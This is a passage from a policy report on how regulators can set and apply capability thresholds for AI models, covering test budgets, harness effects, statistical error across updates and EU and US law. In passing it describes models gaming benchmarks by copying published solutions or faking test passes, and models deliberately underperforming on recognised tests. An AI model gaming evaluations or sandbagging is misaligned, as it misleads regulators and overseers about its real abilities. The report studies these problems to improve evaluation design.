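Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the law concerns software engineering, since copying an answer doesn't demonstrate that skill. But a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. If the law concerns hacking, finding a way into hidden files may be part of the ability it covers.

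A better solution is to close the loophole and run the task again. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report that a leading model had copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved in a 731-task coding benchmark. When they blocked access to GitHub, the website that held the solutions, the model still solved 237 of the 351. Counting every copied solution as a failure would have understated the model's ability, while counting them all as successes would have overstated its score by up to 16 points.

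To close loopholes, Dan and colleagues now cut off nearly all network access and grade each solution in a fresh copy of the test environment. Previously, a program could get full marks by replacing the Python software with a script that printed "PASSED". The wider revision, which also corrected faulty instructions and tests, took 23 engineers 404 hours. A regulator would need to budget for such repairs, especially as METR believes the wording of instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

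### Success rates at larger budgets

The most thorough study of test budgets is AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks. Each model made five attempts at every task without feedback and another five in which it learned whether each answer was right. Models could submit multiple answers within an attempt, and the best one counted. Compaction let them continue after their working memory filled up.

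The table shows the average gain from raising the token budget per attempt above what testers typically use. Where typical budgets vary, the baseline is the top of the range.

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Largest budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
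| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in mathematics and expert knowledge varied widely between models, and the mathematics result comes from only 12 tasks. The gains in software were small partly because typical token budgets were already large. AISI reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%.

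In cybersecurity, McFadyen and colleagues used earlier AISI tests of ten models on 71 short tasks. All ten models' results were still improving at a budget of 50 million tokens. AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the leading models' 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours. The higher figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in AISI's suite takes 12 hours. Larger budgets also made progress look faster, with the trend for models released over the previous year about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens.

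A limit of 50 million tokens per attempt is affordable. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of around $10 per attempt at that limit, and a maximum below $60. It also found that about 8% of tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A developer that set the lower limit to save money would miss these successes however often it repeated the test.

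Feedback also affects scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 when it wasn't. The test should give the model the same feedback an attacker would have, which is usually more in a network attack than in laboratory work.

Extra computing doesn't help every model equally. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), raising the reasoning budget from low to high increased Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of succeeding in all three trials from 32.3% to 55.9%. GPT-5.4's rate rose only from 57.8% to 60.2%, although both models used more than twice as many output tokens. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) found no gain from higher reasoning effort when it tested one model on organising scattered information, but the higher setting used only 12% more tokens. A regulator therefore can't correct every low-budget score by adding the same number of points.

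### When conditions matter more than chance

Whether chance or test conditions add more uncertainty to a result depends largely on the number of trials. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared harnesses across many benchmarks and found that their average effects spanned 8.7 points, compared with 45.1 for models. If the true success rate is 50%, the standard deviation due to chance is about 16 points in a ten-trial test, which is larger than the harness span, and the two are about equal at 33 trials. With several hundred trials, the choice of harness matters more than chance.

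Individual models can show larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5 as scoring 45.9% on the original SWE-Bench Pro with a standardised harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own. If both scores cover the 731 public tasks, each has a standard error of less than 2 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Other comparisons are less clear. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) tested two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, and most of these differences could easily have arisen by chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reported a swing of 26.7 points for GPT-4o on customer-service tasks, but it used only 15 tasks and reported noise of 13.3 points from a single trial.

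Vats and Golev found a 40-fold difference in tokens used per solved task. Under a law that counts success within $1,000, a model could therefore meet the threshold with one harness and miss it with another, even if the two harnesses have similar success rates.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, examined how far more tasks can help, using about 31,000 runs from 22 benchmarks. They measured how reliably a test ranks models on a scale from 0 to 1. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a single benchmark reaches

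V / (V + W/h)

where V is the variance between models, W is the variance that arises because some models suit some harnesses better than others, and h is the number of harnesses. The number of tasks no longer appears in the formula, so only testing with more harnesses can reduce the remaining error. In their data, unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10, and on one web-browsing test only from 0.148 to 0.153.

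Rankings of combinations of model and harness were much more reliable, at 0.935 to 0.994. A legislature could therefore measure a finished product quite consistently, but an attacker may be able to put the same model in another harness. Hardy and colleagues also found that scores were less reliable than rankings on every benchmark, which matters because a fixed legal limit depends on the score.

More trials can make a wrong classification more likely. Suppose a determined user can get a model to succeed 50% of the time, but a weak harness lowers the rate to 40% in the test. The law sets its limit at 50% and clears a model only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its success rate is below that limit. The rule would wrongly clear this model about 46% of the time after 100 trials, and almost every time after 1,000.

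### Comparable scores and determined users

A regulator that fixes the harness, budget and scoring, as the Joint Research Centre proposes, gets comparable scores, but the test might understate what a determined user could obtain from the model. AISI accepts this trade-off in its time-horizon tests. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable, although it says the cap reduces their success.

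The alternative is to let testers try whatever works, which can uncover much more ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an older example. GPT-4 Turbo first exploited 5% of a set of software flaws, but another team's harness raised this to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. The score then depends on the testers' skill and effort, so two developers with equally capable models could face different duties because one tested more thoroughly.

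A low score may also be misleading because the model recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. Barnett and Thiergart note that further training might bring out a hidden ability when people can supply examples of the right behaviour, but not when the ability exceeds what people know how to do. A confidence interval does not correct for deliberate underperformance, since a model that consistently holds back produces consistent results.

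### Letting the regulator's higher result prevail

Under the Joint Research Centre proposal, the regulator's result prevails over the developer's if it is substantially higher, and a law could extend this rule to results from better harnesses or larger budgets. Developers would then have less reason to run weak tests, because the regulator could override a low score. However, the regulator would need enough money and expertise to test models better than the developer does, and for some models it would need the developer's tools.

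Choosing the highest of several scores also makes it more likely that the score is high by luck. If a model's true success rate is 40%, it has a 2.7% chance of scoring at least 50% in a 100-trial test. If the regulator tries five equally good harnesses and keeps the best score, the chance rises to about 13%. The regulator should therefore run fresh trials with the best-scoring harness before relying on its score.

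### Testing at several budgets

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets and comparing models at the same budgets. This keeps scores comparable and shows whether a model was still improving when the test stopped. They measure this improvement by dividing the gain from the last doubling of the budget by log₁₀ 2, which gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget. They treat a result below one point as weak remaining growth.

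Suppose a model succeeds in 44% of attempts with 25 million tokens and 47% with 50 million. Its success rate is rising by about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens, so it might reach 57% with 500 million. Under a law with a 50% limit, the 47% result should not count as proof that the model lacks the ability. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which would require testers to check whether extra computing still lets a model solve harder tasks.

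A flat budget curve isn't conclusive either, because the harness may be limiting the model. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) tested an agent that plans how to spend its budget. The agent kept improving across ranges where ordinary agents often levelled off. A regulator should therefore ask for budget curves from at least two good harnesses before treating a plateau as the model's limit.

### Adding a margin for better elicitation

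A regulator could use the budget curve to calculate the part of the EU code's safety margin that allows for limited test budgets:

margin = gain per tenfold increase × log₁₀(attacker's budget / test budget)

If performance rises by 10 points per tenfold increase in budget and the attacker can spend 100 times the test budget, the margin is 20 points. The formula assumes that this rate of gain stays constant. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that agents kept improving between 100,000 and 100 million tokens, but the gain per tenfold increase eventually declined. After that point the formula gives too large a margin, which errs on the side of caution.

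No such formula can predict a better harness. A margin of a few points would have covered many of the differences that Vats and Golev measured, but not Astra's 37-point difference on ARC-AGI-3. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that safety buffers will always give enough warning, because an advance in elicitation could reveal an early-warning ability and the dangerous one at the same time. A margin is therefore easier to defend for known differences in budget than for future advances in elicitation.

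### Requiring developers to justify their assumptions

*Declare and Justify* (2024), by Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, including the assumption that testers have made an adequate effort to bring out the model's abilities. Outside experts would review the justifications, and regulation could stop development if these were inadequate.

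Barnett and Thiergart think a developer may be able to justify this assumption for misuse by people if its testers have advantages that attackers lack, such as access to a version without safety training or the ability to train the model further on the task. But these advantages largely disappear if the developer releases the model's files or someone steals them. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify the assumption for a model acting on its own, because the model may use abilities that testers failed to find.

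The proposal could stop a lot of AI development if applied strictly, since its authors believe that many of the necessary assumptions can't yet be well justified. A milder version would apply the requirement only to claims that a model is below a threshold. The developer would have to disclose the harness, the budget and the treatment of cheating, and explain why a determined user could not do substantially better. If the regulator rejected the explanation, the duty would apply. This would still require expert judgement, but the developer could no longer use a large number of trials to hide a weak test.

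## Whether a classification stays the same when the model is updated

Even a well-justified test classifies only one version of a model, and the developer will soon release another. If the regulator requires a new test after each update, each test could put the model over the threshold by chance, even if its abilities have not changed.

### Three causes of a changed classification

A model's classification can change because the model itself changed, for instance through further training. It can also change because a new set of trials gave a different observed rate, or because the tasks, scoring, test conditions or limit changed.

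A tester can separate these causes by keeping the old version and testing it again. Suppose the old version scored 42% last year, the update scores 51%, and the limit is 50%. With this year's tasks and tools, the old version scores 49%. Because the old version hasn't changed, its seven-point gain must come from chance or from changes to the test. Only the other two points of the update's nine-point gain might be an improvement in the model. If the old version still scores about 42% on last year's test after many trials, the new test is probably easier.

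This check requires the developer to keep old versions working, which takes storage and computing time but no new research. Without the check, a regulator who sees 42% one year and 51% the next can't tell which of the three causes produced the change.

### False crossings over twelve updates

Suppose a model's true success rate stays at 40% through 12 updates. The duty begins at an observed rate of 50%, and the developer runs 50 new trials after each update. The chance of 25 or more successes in one test is about 9.8%, so the chance of at least one false crossing is

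1 − (1 − 0.098)¹² ≈ 71%

The table compares this test with three alternatives and shows how often each would miss an update that raised the true success rate to 60%.

| Test after each update | Chance of a false crossing in 12 updates | Chance of missing a jump to 60% | Average trials over 12 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 trials | 71% | 6% | 600 |
| 200 trials | 3% | 0.2% | 2,400 |
| 50 trials, then 50 more after any crossing | 11% | 11% | about 660 |
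| 50 trials, then 200 more after any crossing | 0.3% | 6% | about 835 |

In the last two rows, the model enters the class only if it also scores 50% or more on the second test. A second test of 50 trials removes most false crossings and adds little to the cost, but it nearly doubles the chance of missing a real jump, because a dangerous model can now score low on either test. A second test of 200 trials avoids most of that increase. The 835 trials would cost about $33,000 at the $40 a run that Irregular reported for its network challenge, compared with $96,000 for running 200 trials every time.

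The second test must be judged on its own. The model was retested only because its first result was high, and that result was probably due in part to luck, so combining the two results would tend to overstate the model's capability.

A rule based on a confidence limit doesn't make the classification stable either. If the duty applies unless the whole 95% interval is below 50%, this model is exempt only if it succeeds in 17 or fewer of 50 trials, which happens in about 24% of tests. Over 12 tests, its classification would change about four times on average, compared with twice under the observed-rate rule. Requiring proof that a model is below the threshold protects the public better, but developers whose models are near the threshold would find it hard to plan around.

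### Designs that make the class more stable

The simplest improvement is to give both versions the same tasks. Suppose the old version solves 40 of 100 tasks and the update solves 50. If each version had its own set of tasks, chance would produce a gap this large between equally able versions about 20% of the time. With the same tasks, the tester can focus on the tasks where the results differ. If the update solves 14 tasks that the old version failed, and fails 4 that the old version solved, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

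A paired comparison can show that a model improved, but it doesn't show whether the model is above a fixed limit. It also requires testers to reuse tasks, which gives developers more opportunity to train on them. A rule that keeps the old classification unless the comparison shows a change can miss gradual improvement. Twelve updates that each add two points might all pass as "no change", although together they add 24 points. The regulator should compare each update with the last version that went through a full test, not just with the one before it.

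Pooling reduces noise by combining the trials from several updates. If the rule uses the last three tests of 50 trials each, the chance of a false crossing in the 12-update example falls from 71% to at most about 10%, with no extra trials. But if an update raises the true success rate from 40% to 60%, the rule would miss the jump at the first test after the update about 77% of the time, because two-thirds of the pooled trials still come from weaker versions. Pooling makes sense only when there is other evidence that the versions are equally capable.

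A regulator can also set separate limits for entering and leaving the class. Suppose a model's true success rate is exactly 50% and each update is tested with 50 trials. With a single limit of 50%, the model would change class about five times in 12 tests. If it enters at 50% but leaves only when its observed rate falls below 35%, it has a 17% chance of leaving during the 11 updates after it enters. Separate limits disadvantage the developer of a wrongly classified model, because a model with a true rate of 40% that entered by luck would need about four more updates, on average, to leave.

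The most stable rule keeps a model in the class permanently once it has entered. Training-compute thresholds already work in much the same way, because later training can only add to the total. With test scores, however, a single false crossing of the threshold would keep a model in the class permanently, and the chance of at least one grows from 71% after 12 updates to about 91% after 24. The rule also gives developers no reason to remove a dangerous ability. If legislators want this rule, they should at least require a confirming test before a model enters the class.

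Finally, a statute can limit the chance of error across all the tests combined, rather than in each one. Suppose it allows a 5% chance of wrongly classifying a model that is exactly at the limit, divided equally among 12 tests. Each test may then have about a 0.4% chance of error, and a model would need at least 35 successes in 50 trials to enter the class. A model with a true success rate of 60% would reach that score only about 10% of the time.

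The error budget has the opposite effect if it covers wrongful clearance. Under a proof-of-absence rule with a 2.5% chance of error per test, a model exactly at the limit has a 26% chance of being cleared at least once in 12 updates. Dividing a smaller total chance of error among the tests protects the public from developers who release many small updates until one passes. The statute should set the budget for a fixed period, such as a year, and state which error it limits.

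### Three-year averages in American air-quality rules

American air-quality regulators have long dealt with measurements that fluctuate around a legal limit. The Environmental Protection Agency's ozone standard is 0.070 parts per million, but a single reading above that level doesn't breach it. For each monitoring site, the agency finds the highest eight-hour average of each day and takes the fourth-highest of these daily values for the year. It then averages the annual values over three years and compares the result with the limit.

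Suppose a site's annual values are 0.066, 0.076 and 0.067. Under a one-year rule, the area would exceed the 0.070 limit in the second year and meet it again in the third. The three-year average is just under the limit, so the area meets the standard. The agency averages over three years partly because unusual weather would otherwise move areas in and out of compliance and disrupt long-term pollution controls. If the annual values vary independently, averaging three of them reduces the standard deviation by 42%.

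The law also makes it harder to leave the polluted class than to enter it. Even after an area that breached the standard records a good result, the Clean Air Act requires the state to show that permanent and enforceable cuts in emissions caused the improvement, and to adopt a plan to maintain the standard for at least ten years, before the area can leave. An AI statute could similarly require a developer to explain what reduced a model's ability, such as the removal of hazardous knowledge, before the model left the class.

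The averaging itself is less suitable for AI models. If a site's annual value rises from 0.060 to 0.080 and stays there, the three-year average is still only 0.067 after the first year and doesn't exceed the limit until the second. A year's delay may be tolerable when weather causes much of the variation and pollution controls take years to install, but it is much less tolerable for an AI model, because a developer can release an update to millions of users in a day. American authorities also publish daily air-quality readings and warnings, so people can protect themselves before the legal classification changes. A legislature that copied only the three-year average would leave out these readings and warnings.

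### When the law treats an updated model as new

Laws differ on whether an updated model counts as a new model. In the EU, this depends mainly on who makes the change. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's life as beginning with its large pre-training run, which builds its general abilities. Anything the provider does to the model after that, before or after release, counts as development of the same model, however much it improves the model. The provider must keep assessing the risks throughout the model's life.

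A different rule applies to a downstream modifier, a separate company that alters someone else's model. It becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modifier would meet this test by using more than 10²⁵. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission's guidelines use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk.

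A modifier that uses more than a third of the original training compute to change a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission, and the law presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The classification carries over without a capability test. This makes it very stable, but a modifier that had weakened the model would still have to contest the presumption.

In its summary *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick also reads the one-third rule as applying only to downstream companies. The same further training can therefore create a new model if a downstream company does it, but not if the original developer does. This distinction is reasonable for deciding who is responsible, since the original developer is already responsible for its own updates. It doesn't help a regulator decide when an update needs a new capability test.

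The one-third mark is also a weak indicator of improved ability. As Heim and Koessler pointed out, changes made after the main training run can greatly improve a model with little compute, so a modifier could do this and stay far below the mark. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the mark and calls the criterion forward-looking.

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one of its existing models. The act doesn't define "substantially modified", so the developer has to decide whether a new round of training, a larger token budget or a better set of tools counts.

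EU law has a more developed test for high-risk AI systems, which are products such as recruitment software, not the models inside them. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes a related rule for older systems, which fall under the high-risk duties only if their design changes significantly after the start date. These tests don't transfer easily to general-purpose models, which have no single intended purpose. But agreeing on permitted changes in advance could still be useful, for instance to exempt security patches from retesting.

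### Re-evaluation under the EU code

The EU's voluntary code of practice requires re-evaluation when the reasons for accepting a model's risks no longer hold. The version reproduced by the Future of Life Institute gives examples, including a material change in capabilities through further training, new tools or more computing power during use. A provider may therefore have to reassess a model whose files haven't changed. This approach fits the evidence on test conditions better than the one-third rule does.

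If a provider's deliberate change triggers the reassessment, the provider must complete it before the change reaches the market. Providers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or they will release a more capable model within a month. Under the code, better test methods are also a ground for reassessment, even if the model has not changed. Between full assessments, providers run lighter tests at trigger points that they define themselves.

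The code reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. A reference model must either have been on the market before the code appeared or have completed a full assessment that found its risks acceptable. The provider must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. On lightweight benchmarks for general and dangerous abilities, none of the new model's scores may exceed the reference model's by more than "a negligible margin of error".

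Random variation makes that condition difficult to apply. Suppose a provider compares two equally able models on six benchmarks with independent errors. If the provider allows no margin, the new model has about a 50% chance of matching or trailing the reference on each benchmark, but only about a 1.6% chance of doing so on all six. If the standard error of each difference is two percentage points, the provider would need to tolerate measured gains of up to about four points on every benchmark for an equally able model to pass 90% of the time. A gain of that size may not be negligible for a dangerous ability.

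The code also requires providers to allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin". This requires the new model to score below the reference, which conflicts with the margin of error that lets it score slightly above. More trials would reduce the conflict by shrinking both margins, but the code does not specify the size of either.

The comparison could also allow capability to grow gradually across updates. Providers may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk, and the code doesn't require them to compare every update with the same reference model. If each accepted version became the reference for the next, ten gains of two points would add up to 20 points. Keeping the same reference throughout would prevent this.

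### Measuring how far a model's behaviour has changed

A regulator could also decide whether a model is new by measuring how much its behaviour has changed. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) examine this option for the Joint Research Centre in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*. They treat behavioural change as one factor in the legal decision and propose two ways to measure it directly.

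In the first, testers give each version a capability profile, a list of its estimated ability levels in four cognitive domains. The distance between two versions is the sum of the absolute differences:

distance = |change in domain 1| + … + |change in domain 4|

Suppose the original model's ability levels are 3.0, 2.5, 4.0 and 3.5, and the updated model's are 3.5, 2.5, 3.0 and 3.5. The distance between them is the sum of the changes, ignoring sign: 0.5 + 0 + 1.0 + 0 = 1.5. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to the largest single change, partly because the distances for successive updates add up to the total distance as long as each ability keeps moving in the same direction. Adding them would therefore show slow growth that a comparison with only the previous version might miss.

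The distance ignores whether the model got better or worse, so a model that lost a level of ability is as "new" as one that gained a level. That is acceptable for deciding whether two models are distinct, but a capability threshold depends on the direction of the change. Random variation also makes the distance positive even when the model has not changed. If each of the four differences has a standard error of 0.1, two tests of the same model will be about 0.32 apart on average. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model with some randomness will differ from itself on specific inputs, so any cut-off has to be above the distance that random variation alone produces.

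The second method compares the two versions' answers to individual questions. It uses a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probability agreement):

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. For two models that each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly, it is 0.7 × 0.7 for shared correct answers plus 0.3 × 0.3 × ⅓ for shared wrong ones, or 52%. If they actually give the same answer 88% of the time, CAPA is (0.88 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.75. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The full version of CAPA uses the probabilities the models assign to every option, and a simpler one uses only their chosen answers.

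The two methods can give different results. An updated model might solve different questions from the old version but the same number at each level of difficulty, so its answers change while its profile stays the same. Another might give the same answers up to a certain difficulty and then do much better at the next level, which raises its profile even though most answers match.

Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles because general-purpose models do many kinds of work and profiles depend less on the choice of benchmark. But a broad profile can be a weak basis for a threshold on dangerous abilities, because a developer could fine-tune a model to be much better at biology without changing the profile much. Comparing the model's answers to biology questions before and after fine-tuning would be more likely to detect the change. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept this in principle,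 since they describe answer-level measures as suited to narrow changes.

Both methods require extensive testing, so the study also considers proxies that need less of it, such as the money, compute or data used for the modification, or its technical strength. No single proxy works for every kind of change. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, can alter behaviour without further training, and some fine-tuning methods achieve much more than others with the same compute. Adding a skill is also harder than removing one, so the effect of a given amount of compute can vary widely.

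Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose experiments before anyone relies on a proxy. For quantisation, researchers would store several models at 8, 6 and 4 bits per number, measure how much each model's profile changes, and check whether the number of bits predicts the change. If it does, a regulator could translate a limit on behavioural change into a limit on quantisation. Pacchiardi and colleagues report no such test of the Commission's one-third mark.

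They set no numerical threshold for any of these measures because they think the choice depends mainly on policy and law. It would also require data they lack on how many altered models would count as new at each possible cut-off. This is a fair position for scientists advising a regulator, but it means the hardest part of the rule, the threshold itself, still has to be set. They also doubt that developers will soon be able to predict how much a given amount of fine-tuning could change behaviour, so regulators can't yet replace retesting with a limit on training.

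### When the test or the limit changes

A model's classification can change without the model being modified. Under the Joint Research Centre proposal for a fixed score, the regulator would revise the benchmarks, the limit and the measurement instructions every six months. Hobbhahn and colleagues would place the limit between the weakest model that counts as "most advanced" and the strongest that doesn't. As better models appeared, the limit would rise and older models would drop out of the class. DeepSeek-V3, which scored 1.83 in their table, is above the illustrative limit of 0.99 but would drop out if the limit rose to 2.

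A threshold that moves with the leading models is appropriate if the law regulates only those models, as the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities does. It is hard to justify if the concern is a particular danger. A model that can help someone attack a power grid is still dangerous after a competitor releases a better one. For such capabilities, legislators should tie the threshold to the harm and change it only when the harm changes, for instance because defenders have fixed the flaws the model could exploit.

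Changing the test tasks can also move a model across a fixed limit. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes using an enlarged task set. A law with a five-hour limit based on the central estimate would have covered the model only after this change. If METR's correction in March lowered the new estimate by the full 20%, the horizon would be about 4 hours 16 minutes, below the limit again. All three figures are well within the confidence interval of METR's original estimate, so neither crossing would show that the model's ability had changed.

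Some changes to a test correct errors. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a revised version of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of them. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50. If a tester removed seven unsolvable problems from a set of 50, a model that had solved 22 of the original problems would go from 44% to 51% without solving any more.

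In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty tests lower scores and prior exposure raises them, so a regulator couldn't correct old results by a fixed number of points. If a law had named this benchmark, developers' duties would have depended on a test that one of its main users no longer trusted.

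Freezing the test would avoid these changes but preserve its errors. A better approach is to number each version and run several existing models on both the old and the new one before switching. If the models score five points higher on average on the new version, the regulator can raise the limit by five points, or keep it and explain why the old limit was too lenient. The average gain won't fit every model, so models near the limit need a full retest. The regulator should correct clear errors promptly but change the limit only on announced dates, so that developers know which rule will apply to their next release.

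### Weighing stability against a missed jump

A stable classification matters to developers because security measures, staff and outside assessments take time to arrange. It also matters to the public because a company that expects its duties to lapse after the next test has little reason to invest in meeting them. Bertuzzi describes a similar tension between adapting the rules and keeping the law predictable in the dispute over the EU's compute threshold.

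However, a difference that looks like noise may be a real increase in capability. The newer version of Claude Mythos Preview scored 60% on AISI's network-attack test, but pooling its results with the earlier version's gives 45%, below a 50% limit. If the newer version really was stronger, as AISI's second simulation suggests, a rule that averaged the two would have kept it out of the class because of the earlier version's failures.

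A legislature can reduce this conflict by making the first crossing provisional. After a result of 50% or more in 50 trials, the developer would immediately notify the regulator and protect the model's files, then run 200 new trials. Costlier duties would begin only if the second test confirmed the result. In the 12-update example, a model with a true rate of 40% would trigger the provisional duties slightly more than once on average, but would have a 0.3% chance of entering the class permanently. An update that raised the true rate to 60% would trigger the provisional duties 94% of the time.

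The first crossing could also delay the release until the second test is complete. The wait may be short for automated tests, because developers can run the trials in parallel, but it could last months if the test measures how much a model helps people in a laboratory. The regulator may then have to rely on a paired comparison using quicker tests and keep the existing class until the laboratory results arrive. If the update shows a clear gain on the quicker tests, it would be safer to apply the stricter duties in the meantime.
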